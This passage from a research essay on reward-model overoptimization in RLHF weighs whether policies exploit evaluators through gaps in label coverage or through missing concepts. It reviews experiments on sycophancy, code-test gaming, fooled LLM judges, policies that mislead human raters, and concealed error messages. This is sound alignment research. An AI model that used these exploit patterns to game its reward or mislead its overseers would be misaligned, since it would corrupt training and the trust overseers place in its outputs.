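| Classifier, exploits selected without the arrow | 0.78 | 0.74 |
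| Classifier, exploits selected with the arrow | 0.82 | 0.79 |

In the reversed test, the genuine responses had poor alignment and the exploits had good alignment. The classifier still worked, so it can't have relied mainly on the arrow. Circularity is therefore a good reason to discount the plot but not the classifier.

An AUC of 0.82 is moderate. The paper also reports that the classifier misclassifies only about 4 to 9% of responses. Error rates that low imply an AUC of at least 0.85, so the two sets of figures presumably describe different responses.

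These tests don't rule out another shortcut, in which the classifier recognizes which source wrote the text. The genuine examples came from an existing dataset, while the exploits came from a model trained to find them. When the researchers stopped filtering that model's outputs for signs of exploitation, the AUC was still 0.74, so telling the sources apart could account for much of the result.

Differences in authorship probably don't account for all of the classifier's performance. A classifier trained on sycophancy or padding did only slightly better than chance on code gaming, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.58, although the exploits there also came from a trained model. During reinforcement learning, where one policy writes every response, cutting the reward for suspected exploits reduced code gaming from 56.9% to 18.4% of responses and slightly increased the share of programs that passed held-out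 tests. A classifier that detected only authorship would have had trouble doing that, though it might have pushed the policy towards the style of the dataset. A cleaner experiment would take both the genuine responses and the exploits from the same policy.

If we accept the result, it is evidence that the reward model has the concepts needed to recognise these three exploits. It is little evidence that policies exploit reward models by leaving the training distribution, because the paper treats these exploits as in-distribution errors caused by biased labels. A reward model can represent flattery and still reward it if the labellers did.

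### Whether decodable information is a concept

A classifier may be able to detect a concept from a reward model's activations even if the reward model doesn't have that concept. The text of a response already contains the evidence that a good enough reader would need, so a powerful classifier might work out the concept itself. In the earlier supplement example, the activations might separately encode that a source mentions random assignment and that the answer makes a causal claim. A classifier could combine these to identify well-supported answers even if the reward model never combines them.

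The classifier's size therefore matters. Beigi and colleagues used classifiers of 25 to 50 million parameters, roughly 8 to 17 times the size of the smallest complete reward model in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Classifiers of 5 to 10 million parameters reached AUCs of only 0.65 to 0.76, and for code gaming they needed the largest of the classifiers they adopted.

This helps decide between the accounts because a standard reward model's score is a weighted sum of its last-layer activations. If another weighted sum could separate exploits from good responses, the reward model could have scored them correctly with different last-layer weights, and the problem is in the labels or the training. If only a large network can separate them, no choice of those weights would have been enough. The last layer would then be misspecified, like the score aL that could never peak at the right length,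 and the earlier layers would have to change.

Simple classifiers of this kind, called linear probes, can recover answers that a model's output contradicts. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice's name and tested them on hard questions with Bob's. The best method closed 75% of the gap between the models' untruthful and truthful behaviour. A reward model's score could likewise contradict information in its activations.

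But the experiment also shows how probes can mislead. When the model answers correctly, its answer matches the truth, so a probe trained on those cases may learn to track either. Probes on middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the output. Probes with random weights also sometimes did fairly well, once the researchers reversed those that did worse than chance. Probing a reward model therefore requires testing several layers, using cases in which the score is wrong, and comparing the results with those of random probes. Mallen and colleagues also taught each model the correct answers and the errors in the same round of fine-tuning, so the study shows that probes can find knowledge a model has, but not how often a reward model has the knowledge it needs.

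### Giving the reward model the policy's activations

If a reward model lacks distinctions that the policy has, access to the policy's activations should help it. In January 2026, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* introduced a method for this. A small module combines the policy's last-layer activations with the reward model's own, and the method trains this module and the final scoring layer further after each policy update. This training needs no new labels because, for each prompt, it treats the response that the reward model scored highest as preferred and the one it scored lowest as rejected.

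The table gives results for a Llama 3 policy on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges answers against those of a reference model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Reward model during training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, without policy activations | 28.4% | 30.2% |
| Scoring layer updated, without policy activations | 31.0% | 31.8% |
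| Policy activations added, no updates | 24.4% | 27.4% |
| Random noise in place of policy activations | 25.4% | 26.4% |
| Policy activations added, with updates | 34.5% | 38.2% |

Continually updating the scoring layer accounts for 2.6 of the 6.1 points gained on the length-controlled measure and 1.6 of the 8.0 points gained on the raw one. The remaining gains appeared when the policy's activations were added. However, the full method also trains the extra module, so it has more parameters to adjust than the version that updates only the scoring layer. The noise control shows only that the module needs meaningful input, which is a fairly weak requirement.

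To support the ontological account, the results would have to show more specifically that the policy's own concepts made the difference. Any capable language model that processed the response would supply a second set of features, and the main comparisons don't include activations from an unrelated model or from a frozen copy of the starting policy. If the frozen copy worked equally well, the activations would not need to keep up with the changing policy. They would not need to come from the policy at all if an unrelated model worked equally well.

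Some of the results look like a general improvement. The updated reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons rose from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%, even though changes in the policy should matter little for judging a fixed set of responses. Activations from a policy of only 3 billion parameters also helped a reward model of 8 billion, raising the raw win rate from 26.0% to 31.2%. That gain seems more likely to have come from extra features and extra training than from concepts that the smaller model had and the larger one lacked.

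### Why ensembles miss shared errors

Comparing several reward models can reveal errors on which their scores differ, but not errors they share. Suppose five models give a worthless response scores of 3, −1, 2, −2 and 0.5. The average is only 0.5, and the wide spread is a sign that the labels didn't determine the score. If the same models give a worthless but flattering response 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.0 and 2.0, there is no such sign, and a cautious developer who used only the lowest score would still reward flattery.

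We can think of each model's error as a part that all the models share plus a part of its own. If the individual parts are independent, averaging five models divides the variance of those parts by five but leaves the shared part unchanged. Disagreement between the models measures only the individual parts.

Beigi and colleagues compared two ensemble methods with their classifier. One averaged several reward models, and the other used disagreement between reward models to find responses for retraining. These are the results for Llama 3.1:

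| Method | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| One reward model, no protection | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Average of an ensemble | 49.8% | 40.6% |
| Retraining guided by disagreement | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Classifier on activations | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Both ensemble methods helped, so some of the exploited errors were specific to individual models. The paper attributes much of what remained to biases in the models' shared training data. That is plausible for sycophancy, but the results would look the same if the models had extrapolated in the same way or lacked the same concept. The same ambiguity applies to the lists that Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles rewarded. Disagreement between reward models is also ambiguous, since models with different pretraining may disagree partly because they represent the responses differently.

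### Results that would separate the accounts

A direct test would compare the policy's activations with the reward model's. In the citation example, suppose one policy has written many answers whose sources support the claims and many whose sources don't. Experts would read the sources and sort the answers into these two groups. Researchers would then pair supported answers with unsupported ones that have similar proxy rewards, lengths and styles, train equally simple probes at several layers of both networks, and test the probes on new topics. They would also measure how far the exploited answers lie from the reward model's labelled data, because distance from the starting policy is not a substitute for this measurement.

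| Distinction in the policy's activations | Distinction in the reward model's activations | Exploited answers compared with labelled ones | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Far away | The distributional account |
| Present | Present | Close, and the labels contain the same error | An in-distribution error |
| Present | Absent | Close or far away | The ontological account |
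| Absent | Absent | Close or far away | Not the ontological account, since the policy doesn't track the distinction either |

The most specific evidence for a gap in concepts would be a distinction that the policy's activations encode and the reward model's do not, but missing information could produce the same result. The policy may have written its answer with access to the source, or to notes that the reward model never received. Researchers could check this by running the policy's network on only the text that the reward model receives. If the distinction disappears from the policy's activations, the reward model lacked information. If it remains, the text contained enough information to make the distinction, and only the policy's network represented it.

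The policy might also represent a distinction without using it. Mallen and colleagues found that among probe directions that predicted the truth about equally well, some affected a model's output far more than others. Researchers could test this by removing the distinction from the policy's activations and seeing whether the exploitation stops. If the policy still cites sources that don't support its claims just as often, it was probably choosing them for another reason, such as their impressive titles.

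## Whether new or reweighted labels repair the reward model

Researchers can also test the accounts without looking inside either network. They can collect labels on the policy's current outputs, retrain the reward model and see whether the exploitation stops. If the reward model failed only because no label covered those outputs, the new labels should fix it. If the labellers can't see what is wrong with an output, or have no concept of it, they will repeat their mistake and the new labels will reinforce it.

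A failed repair wouldn't identify the cause by itself, since biased labellers or a reward model that can't express the right score would also make it fail. Most experiments use a gold reward model instead of human labellers, so they can show whether better labels would help but not whether people would supply them.

### What repeated retraining should gain

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model several times during optimization. Under that formula, a policy that moves a distance d from its starting point gains d(α − β log d) in gold reward, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose developers cover the same distance in k equal rounds, each with a newly trained reward model. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k rounds together gain

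d(α − β log d + β log k)

Splitting the optimization into k rounds therefore adds β d log k to the gold reward. For example, with α = 1, β = 0.4 and a single reward model, the gold reward peaks at 1.8 when d is about 4.5 and falls to 0.8 at d = 10, which is a KL divergence of 100 nats.

| Rounds | Gold reward at d = 10 | Added by the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | – |
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
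| 4 | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 0.9 |

The estimate assumes that distances add up from round to round and that α and β stay constant. Treating β as constant comes close to assuming the distributional account, because it means that new labels make the reward model as reliable around the current policy as the first reward model was around the starting policy. If the reward model lacked a category that mattered more as the policy changed, we would expect β to rise.

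The formula can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds. With 1,000 rounds it would predict a gold reward of 28 in this example, because it overestimates the gain from very short rounds. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail below some minimum distance, which they leave to later work. They also note that retraining leaves the α term unchanged, so it doesn't remove the losses they attribute to noise.

### Four rounds of retraining

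In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated retraining. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled them. The researchers then trained a proxy of 70 or 160 million parameters and optimized a policy of 410 million parameters against it.

With only one round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances if each round restarted from the original policy. Pooling the labels from all rounds gave the best results, but it also gave the last reward model four times as many labels as the first. Training each reward model on only the newest labels is a fairer comparison, because each model then had no more labels than the first. The results still improved substantially,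 so the labels helped partly because they covered the right outputs, as the distributional account predicts.

The experiment may overstate the benefit of more labels, because the first reward model was trained on so few. In their own setup, Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. They also found that training four times on the same comparisons didn't change the gold reward, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

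The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four, whichever design Wolf and colleagues used. This could have more ordinary causes than a flaw that labels can't fix. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that each round adds less than the one before. The labels also come from the previous round's policy, and the next policy moves beyond them. In every round, the difference between the proxy's and the gold model's score distributions began to grow again at high KL divergence.

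The 160-million-parameter proxy reward models consistently beat the 70-million-parameter ones, so part of the remaining error came from the network rather than the labels. Either account could explain this result too.

One result suggests that retraining the reward model may not be enough if the policy has already been damaged. Gao and colleagues' estimate assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy. When Wolf and colleagues did this, using a sample of labels from all rounds, they got their worst results, and the average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. They attribute this to the policy's outputs becoming less varied, which left little for later rounds to improve. When they used the same labels but restarted the policy each round, the results improved in every round. A test of whether new labels repair a reward model should therefore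 restart the policy each round. Otherwise, researchers may mistake damage to the policy for a failure of the labels.

### Reweighting existing labels

If the problem is that labels cover the wrong outputs, developers might be able to fix it without collecting new labels. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) retrained reward models on the original comparisons but gave more weight to those that the current policy is more likely to produce than the original policy was. A comparison's weight is the probability of both responses under the current policy divided by their probability under the original policy. If the current policy is three times as likely to write one response and half as likely to write the other, the weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

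They tested this on summarizing Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model as labeller and judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred the policy's response to a reference response, both under ordinary training and when they retrained the reward model twice during policy training.

| Task and policy | Ordinary training | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|
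| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several runs. The gains were much larger for summaries than for the chatbot. The method also helped when GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, raising the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%. A rival method that generated new responses from the policy and labelled them synthetically did worse than ordinary training in three of four comparisons, which suggests that labels on current outputs help little unless they add new information.

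#### What the theory assumes

Ackermann and colleagues treat overoptimization as a distribution shift problem. They argue that ordinary RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels, because the reward model that best fits the starting policy's responses generally differs from the one that best fits the current policy's.

This argument assumes that the reward model can't represent the true reward. The paper says this is generally true, and describes its result as covariate shift under misspecification. If the reward model could represent the true reward, unlimited labels would lead to it, because the language models give every response some probability and the labels would therefore cover every response. The reward model would then fit every policy's responses equally well.

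The paper's argument about unlimited labels therefore depends on a limit on what the reward model can express, even though its framing resembles the distributional account. If the reward model can express the true reward, reweighting corrects nothing when labels are unlimited and makes the estimates noisier when they are not, as the covariate-shift theory implies. If it can't, reweighting gives the closest approximation it can express for the responses the policy currently produces.

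That compromise can be surprisingly good. In the earlier length example, quality was L − L²/8 and the reward model could only give scores of the form aL. No single score of that form leads the policy to the best length, 400 words, but a series of them can. When the labels are concentrated on answers of around 200 words, the learned a is about 0.5 and the policy writes longer answers. At 400 words a is zero, and at 600 words it is about −0.5, so the policy writes shorter answers. With small enough steps, the policy settles near 400 words. In a toy experiment in the paper, reweighting the labels similarly allowed a reward model with only four hidden units to lead a policy close to the best action.

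Reweighting can also help when the reward model lacks a concept. In the earlier citation example, suppose labellers can open the sources but the reward model can only detect that there is a citation, so it still scores cited answers at about 1.6. If the policy shifts to unsupporting citations, reweighting lowers the score towards −2, the true value of answers with those citations, because the weights depend on the policy's probabilities, which differ between the two kinds of citation. This removes the exploit, but the reward model also stops rewarding citations that support the answer. An improvement from reweighting is therefore not evidence that coverage was the only problem, and reweighting would not help if labellers couldn't tell the two kinds of citation apart.

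Reweighting also needs some labelled responses of the right kind. If no labelled answer is longer than 200 words, reweighting gives no information about answers of 800 words. The paper's bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight, so giving some comparisons 100 times their original weight means that the same guarantee requires about 10,000 times as many labels.

#### How much the weights contributed

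It isn't clear that the weights produced most of the measured gain. To limit noise, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001 in their main language-model experiments. A comparison that has become a million times more likely then counts only about 1.4% more, and one whose probability has fallen by 100 nats still keeps 90% of its weight. When they tried powers up to 0.03, the win rate varied between 70.0% and 74.4% with no clear trend, against 64.4% for ordinary training. If the weights produced most of the gain, we would expect the win rate to depend more on the power.

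The method also moves the reference point of the KL penalty from the starting policy to the latest one. In a single-run comparison on summaries, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5% with the original reward model, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came without repairing the reward model, apparently because the old penalty had kept the policy from making improvements that the original reward model already rewarded.

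Some of the rest might come from retraining itself, even with equal weights. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same labels make different errors, so a policy that has exploited one may not be able to exploit its replacement in the same way. The ablation doesn't include a model retrained with equal weights, which would have shown how much the reweighting added.

### Retraining on discovered exploits

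Beigi and colleagues ran a more targeted test. As a control for their classifier, they took the responses of their exploit-finding model, which they call the Hacker, used them to retrain the reward model in the standard way and then optimized a new policy against it. The results for Llama 3.1 were:

| Exploit | Before optimization | After ordinary training | After retraining on exploits | Share of the increase removed |
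|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 73% |
| Response length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 79% |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 46% |

The shares for the other two models, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, were within about three points of these. So labelled exploits removed most of the added sycophancy and length but less than half of the added code gaming.

For sycophancy, 9 points of the increase remained. Beigi and colleagues think the policy eventually finds ways around a reward model that developers fix only once. If so, the remainder is still a coverage problem, and another round of exploits and labels should shrink it. Errors in the original comparisons could also explain the remainder, since retraining on exploits leaves the labellers' preference for agreement in the data. The exploit data may also contain errors, because checks confirmed only 71% of the Hacker's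 outputs as exploits.

The reward model might also be unable to fully separate exploits from good answers. That would fit with retraining working least well on code gaming, where the paper describes the evidence of exploitation in the activations as hardest to separate with a simple classifier. It would also fit the sycophancy test, where the policy's helpfulness score fell from 79.2 to 70.4 after retraining, possibly because the reward model had started to penalize good answers that resembled exploits. The classifier kept helpfulness at 78.6 and cut sycophancy further, to 36.4%. But on code, retraining hardly changed the share of programs that passed held-out tests (36.8% against 37.1%), so there is little sign of the same trade-off there.

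A second round of exploits would help distinguish between these explanations. If the remaining sycophancy fell by a similar proportion each time, missing coverage would be the most likely cause. If it stayed near 43%, the next step would be to train a larger reward model on the same labels.

Even the large first improvement doesn't show that poor coverage was the original fault. The retraining data came from a procedure designed to find exploits, which already relied on a definition of an exploit, so the data supplied better judgements as well as better coverage. Labellers who like being agreed with might have preferred the same sycophantic answers.

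### When the labellers are misled

New labels from the same people won't help if the new outputs fool them. For example, a simulated robotic hand from 2017 only seemed to grasp a ball. Labelling its latest attempts would have covered the exploit thoroughly, but the labellers would still have rewarded it because they lacked information about depth.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen and colleagues (2024), studies the problem in ordinary language tasks. As Lang and Forré summarize it, people with limited time or expertise judged answers to questions and programming tasks, and the models led them to overrate the work. These people could read the answers and knew what it means for an answer to be wrong, but they lacked time or skill. That is closer to missing information than to missing a concept, although someone without expertise might also lack a concept needed to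 recognize a particular bug. More labels collected under the same time limit would probably repeat the mistakes, but giving people more time or a set of tests to run might prevent them.

The theory of partial observation by Lang and colleagues deals entirely with missing information. In their example of an assistant that hides error messages, whether new labels help depends on what the labellers believe about a silent log. Suppose, with made-up values, that a failed installation is worth −3 if the log shows the error and −5 if the assistant hides it, while skipping the installation is worth 0. Labellers who think a silent log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure, and otherwise means the installation was skipped, will value it at −0.5 and prefer it to a visible error. More rounds of labelling won't change that preference unless the labellers come to believe the chance is above 60%.

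Developers could therefore improve the labels just by telling labellers how often the assistant now hides a failure behind a silent log, without showing them any hidden messages. But labellers would then mark down every silent log, including those where the assistant had hidden nothing. Lang and colleagues show that distrust also causes a problem they call overjustification, in which the policy sacrifices real value to make its good work visible. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan next week's. To reward honest silence and punish concealment, labellers need to see whether the assistant hid anything in each silent log.

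#### Learning from the cases people can judge

Lang and Forré distinguish the features an output has from those the labeller believes it has, and they use this distinction to correct some labels without showing people anything more. In one of their examples, people rate programs for features that include validity and security vulnerabilities, but they overlook the only vulnerability present. Their ratings would be the same whether they hated or loved vulnerabilities, so a system that learned from those ratings might reward vulnerable code.

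Adding one program in which the labellers notice a vulnerability solves the problem. Suppose they rate it −3 and give a rating of 1 to a program that looks the same except that it seems to lack the vulnerability. The vulnerability must then lower the rating by 4 points. If the second program has one that they missed, developers can correct its rating from 1 to −3, even though the labellers would still get it wrong if asked again.

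The correction requires developers to know which features each program has and which of them the labellers noticed. Lang and Forré suggest that a large AI model's internal features could replace this knowledge if a simple linear map can translate them into human features and beliefs. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the proposal. The proposal also depends on labellers having the relevant concepts. People who had never heard of security vulnerabilities wouldn't react to one in any program, so their ratings wouldn't show how much a vulnerability lowers a program's value.

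### An experiment to separate the causes

None of these cases clearly involves a missing concept, so they don't show whether labels ever fail for that reason. The most informative experiment would be to have different groups of people label the same exploits and then to retrain the reward model on each group's labels.

The earlier supplement example would suit this. The policy has learned to support health claims with surveys, where a careful reader would want randomized trials. Experts first identify answers that exploit the reward model in this way and pair each with a sounder answer of similar length and style. Researchers then randomly assign the original labellers to four groups. The first group sees only the answers, as in the original labelling. The second can also open the sources. The third sees only the answers but gets a lesson on why trials are better evidence than surveys. The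 fourth gets both the lesson and the sources.

Researchers would measure how often each group agrees with the experts and whether a policy optimized against the retrained reward model still exploits it. Every policy should start from the same point, because policies recovered badly in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

| Who recognizes the exploits | Does retraining on their labels stop the exploitation? | Likely cause |
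|---|---|---|
| Every group, including the original one | Yes | Missing labels, as the distributional account holds |
| Only the groups with access to the sources | Yes | Missing information |
| Only the groups that had the lesson | Yes | A missing concept |
| Only the group with both | Yes | Missing information and a missing concept |
| At least one group | No, even with many labels | A reward model that can't express the distinction |
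| No group | Not worth testing | A shared bias, or a lack of time or skill |

The lesson should teach the concept through examples from other subjects, such as education or farming, because telling people to mark down health claims based on surveys would simply give them the answer. The untaught groups should get an equally long lesson on something irrelevant, in case any lesson makes people more attentive.

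Measuring agreement would take relatively few labels. If untaught labellers agreed with the experts 50% of the time and taught ones 65%, about 170 independent judgements per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Retraining needs many more labels, probably thousands if Gao and colleagues' threshold applies here, so researchers could measure agreement first and retrain only on labels from groups that recognized the exploits.

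If access to the sources were enough, developers might not have to provide it for every label. Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few expensive labels based on full observation with many cheap ones based on partial observation. If the result depended on the lesson, it would be harder to act on, because developers would have to know which concept to teach. The experiment can only cover exploits that some experts already understand.

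## Whether the gap widens as the policy becomes more capable

Researchers can also test for a mismatch in concepts without knowing in advance which concept is missing, by keeping the evaluator fixed, making the policy more capable and checking whether exploitation gets worse. If such a mismatch drives overoptimization, a more capable policy should show a wider gap between proxy and gold rewards under equal optimization pressure, because its richer model of the world contains more distinctions that the evaluator can't express. If only coverage matters, the damage should depend on how far the policy's outputs have moved from the labelled ones, however capable the policy is.

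The scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, which doesn't involve concepts, makes this more precise. It measures the possible gain in standard deviations of gold reward across the starting policy's responses, so the policy's capability matters only through that spread and its average gold reward at the start. If one policy's responses vary half as much in gold reward as another's, the limit on its gain is half as high. The experiments used a single starting policy, so they didn't test this prediction.

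### An early comparison of two policy sizes

Gao and colleagues mostly used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, but they also optimized one with 6 billion against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The gap between proxy and gold rewards was almost the same for both policies, and gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though they had expected the larger policy to overoptimize faster. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization.

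They saw similar results with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. That comparison is more informative because the smaller policy had fewer parameters than the proxy and the larger one had more. If a policy exploits its evaluator mainly because it has a richer set of concepts, we might expect the two policies to behave differently.

Still, two model sizes from 2022 can't establish a trend. Both policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations, and Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra parameters may only have helped the larger one imitate those demonstrations more accurately. The gold model also had only 6 billion parameters, so the experiment could not detect damage that depended on distinctions the gold model lacked. Gao and colleagues also warn that their scaling laws might break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

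### More capable agents and flawed reward formulas

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found a strong effect of capability outside language modelling. They trained agents on nine flawed reward formulas in simulations of traffic, COVID policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game, and varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward. True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly once the networks reached a certain size.

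In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car merging onto a highway. The true goal includes short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slows the traffic slightly. Larger ones stop it on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway keep their speed, but the passengers in the stopped car don't reach their destination.

Pan and colleagues call four of the nine flaws ontological, meaning that the proxy uses different quantities from the true reward to capture the same idea, such as speed instead of commute time. The true reward fell in three of those four cases, but in only one of the four where the proxy used the right quantities with the wrong weights. We would expect this if omitted distinctions do the most harm, though there are only four cases of each kind. These flaws also don't show that the designers lacked a concept, since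 they understood commute time.

These results aren't direct evidence about coverage, because the proxy rewards were formulas with no training labels. They also don't separate the effect of richer concepts from that of better search. Pan and colleagues define an agent's optimization power as the range of policies it can effectively search. One way they increased it was to let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, which left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More capable agents can therefore do more damage at the same proxy reward, but finer control of a car doesn't require any new concept.

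### Larger language models with a fixed judge

Several 2026 experiments use a language model as the evaluator and vary the size of the policy. They give little support to the prediction that a more capable policy exploits its evaluator more.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, checked each answer against a list of criteria and supplied the reward. Three much stronger models checked the same criteria but were not used in training. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share of GPT-4o-mini's newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected. This share began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at every policy size.

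All three policies reached similar proxy rewards, but the larger ones received higher rewards from the stronger judges. The gap between the two rewards was therefore narrower for larger policies, contrary to the prediction. But a more capable policy can also raise its proxy reward by giving better medical answers, so a narrower gap doesn't show that it is worse at exploiting the judge. Even the 32-billion-parameter policy may not have had a richer set of concepts than GPT-4o-mini.

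Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found opposite trends with two judges of 4 billion parameters each. They trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using these judges and a gold judge of 32 billion. One of the smaller judges reasoned before choosing between two stories, and the other chose immediately.

With the reasoning judge, the gold rating of the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the 460 steps. With the judge that chose immediately, larger policies reached higher gold ratings, and the largest peaked at step 450. The early decline with the reasoning judge looks like what the ontological account predicts, but the size difference between policy and judge was the same with both judges,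 so the judge's training or reasoning must have mattered too. Raychev and colleagues also compared the policies by training step rather than KL divergence, so the largest policy may have moved further from its starting point in 130 steps than the smaller ones did.

#### Varying the policy and the judge together

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, came closer to a direct test by combining two policy sizes with several judges. The policies solved grade-school maths problems, and each judge estimated whether an answer was correct without seeing the reference answer. Wang measured the share of wrong answers each judge accepted, then calculated a "fooled fraction", which is the increase in that share during training divided by the largest increase possible. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 22% of the larger policy's wrong answers at the start and 54%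 late in training, an increase of 32 points out of a possible 78, which gives a fooled fraction of 0.41.

| Judge | Fooled fraction, 0.5B policy | Fooled fraction, 1.5B policy | Steps to reach 0.3, 0.5B policy | Steps to reach 0.3, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.98 | 0.97 | 14 | 17 |
| Llama 3B | 0.83 | 0.80 | 19 | 34 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.82 | 0.65 | 17 | 23 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.37 | 0.41 | 49 | 45 |

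For three of the four judges, the larger policy fooled the judge later and slightly less often. The judge's quality mattered more. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, the fooled fraction had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but only −0.30 with the difference in skill between judge and policy. The confidence interval for the weaker correlation included zero.

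One detail does fit the prediction. Before training, all four judges were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from the larger policy. The larger policy's mistakes may be more convincing, or it may fail mainly on problems that are also hard for the judges.

The experiment is weaker evidence about policies that are more capable than their judges, because only one judge was smaller than its policy, and that judge could solve about as many of the problems itself. The mistakes that fooled the judges were also ordinary. In one, the policy correctly found that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. It is implausible that the judge accepted this answer because it lacks the concept of addition. Accuracy also didn't rise noticeably before it fell, so the experiment measures exploitation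 without the usual overoptimization curve.

Wang also describes experiments by Kenton and colleagues (2026) with a judge weaker than the policy. Weakening the judge further sped up exploitation. This supports the view that weak evaluators are easier to exploit, but the experiments don't test whether strong policies exploit them more.

### Evidence from other kinds of evaluator

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models using tests with known holes as the evaluator. A program could pass these tests without solving the task, for example by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. Larger models began to reason explicitly about the tests and how to satisfy them. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of exploits rose to about 65% by the end of training.

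The 14-billion-parameter model also came to represent the difference between passing the tests and solving the task. The researchers showed it the same set of exploits throughout training. Its reasoning described the program as wrong in 11% of cases at step 40 and 74% at step 200. Removing the related directions from its activations cut the rate of exploits by 26 percentage points and barely changed its coding accuracy in a separate test. This is fairly direct evidence that a policy can use a distinction its evaluator lacks. However, the intervention also made the model fail the flawed tests more often, so it may have disrupted more than exploitation.

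The result fits the ontological account if the evaluator is the test suite, which has no category for solving the task, but not if it is the people who wrote the tests, since any programmer would recognise the trick. Skill could also explain why larger models, rather than small ones, began to reason about the tests. A small model may rarely write a working exploit by chance, and training can't reinforce an exploit the model never writes.

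In two other settings, more capable policies exploited flawed rewards less. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that exploitation fell in an image-safety task as policies grew to 32 billion parameters, although 11.9% of it remained even under the better of two reward designs. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' results on visible and hidden tests. Both strong and weak agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger agents did better on the hidden ones.

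Comparisons between different models are hard to interpret, because the models differ in much more than capability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, does not infer any general effect of scale from them. It cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the reward in 0.6% of cases and a version of it given further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The two models are the same size, so training alone can change the rate by a factor of more than 20.

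A more capable policy is usually better both at the task and at finding exploits, and these have opposite effects on the gap. Ability at the task may matter more where honest answers already earn most of the reward, as in the medical experiment, while ability to exploit may matter more where an exploit takes skill and earns more reward than doing the task honestly, as in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation. We therefore can't tell from the direction of the trend whether the policy's extra concepts caused the exploitation.

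### A claim about differences between policy and evaluator

*Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* (Liu, 2026) claims that overoptimization gets stronger when the policy and evaluator differ in architecture and in the kinds of input they can handle. That would support the ontological account almost directly, but the experiment doesn't measure overoptimization.

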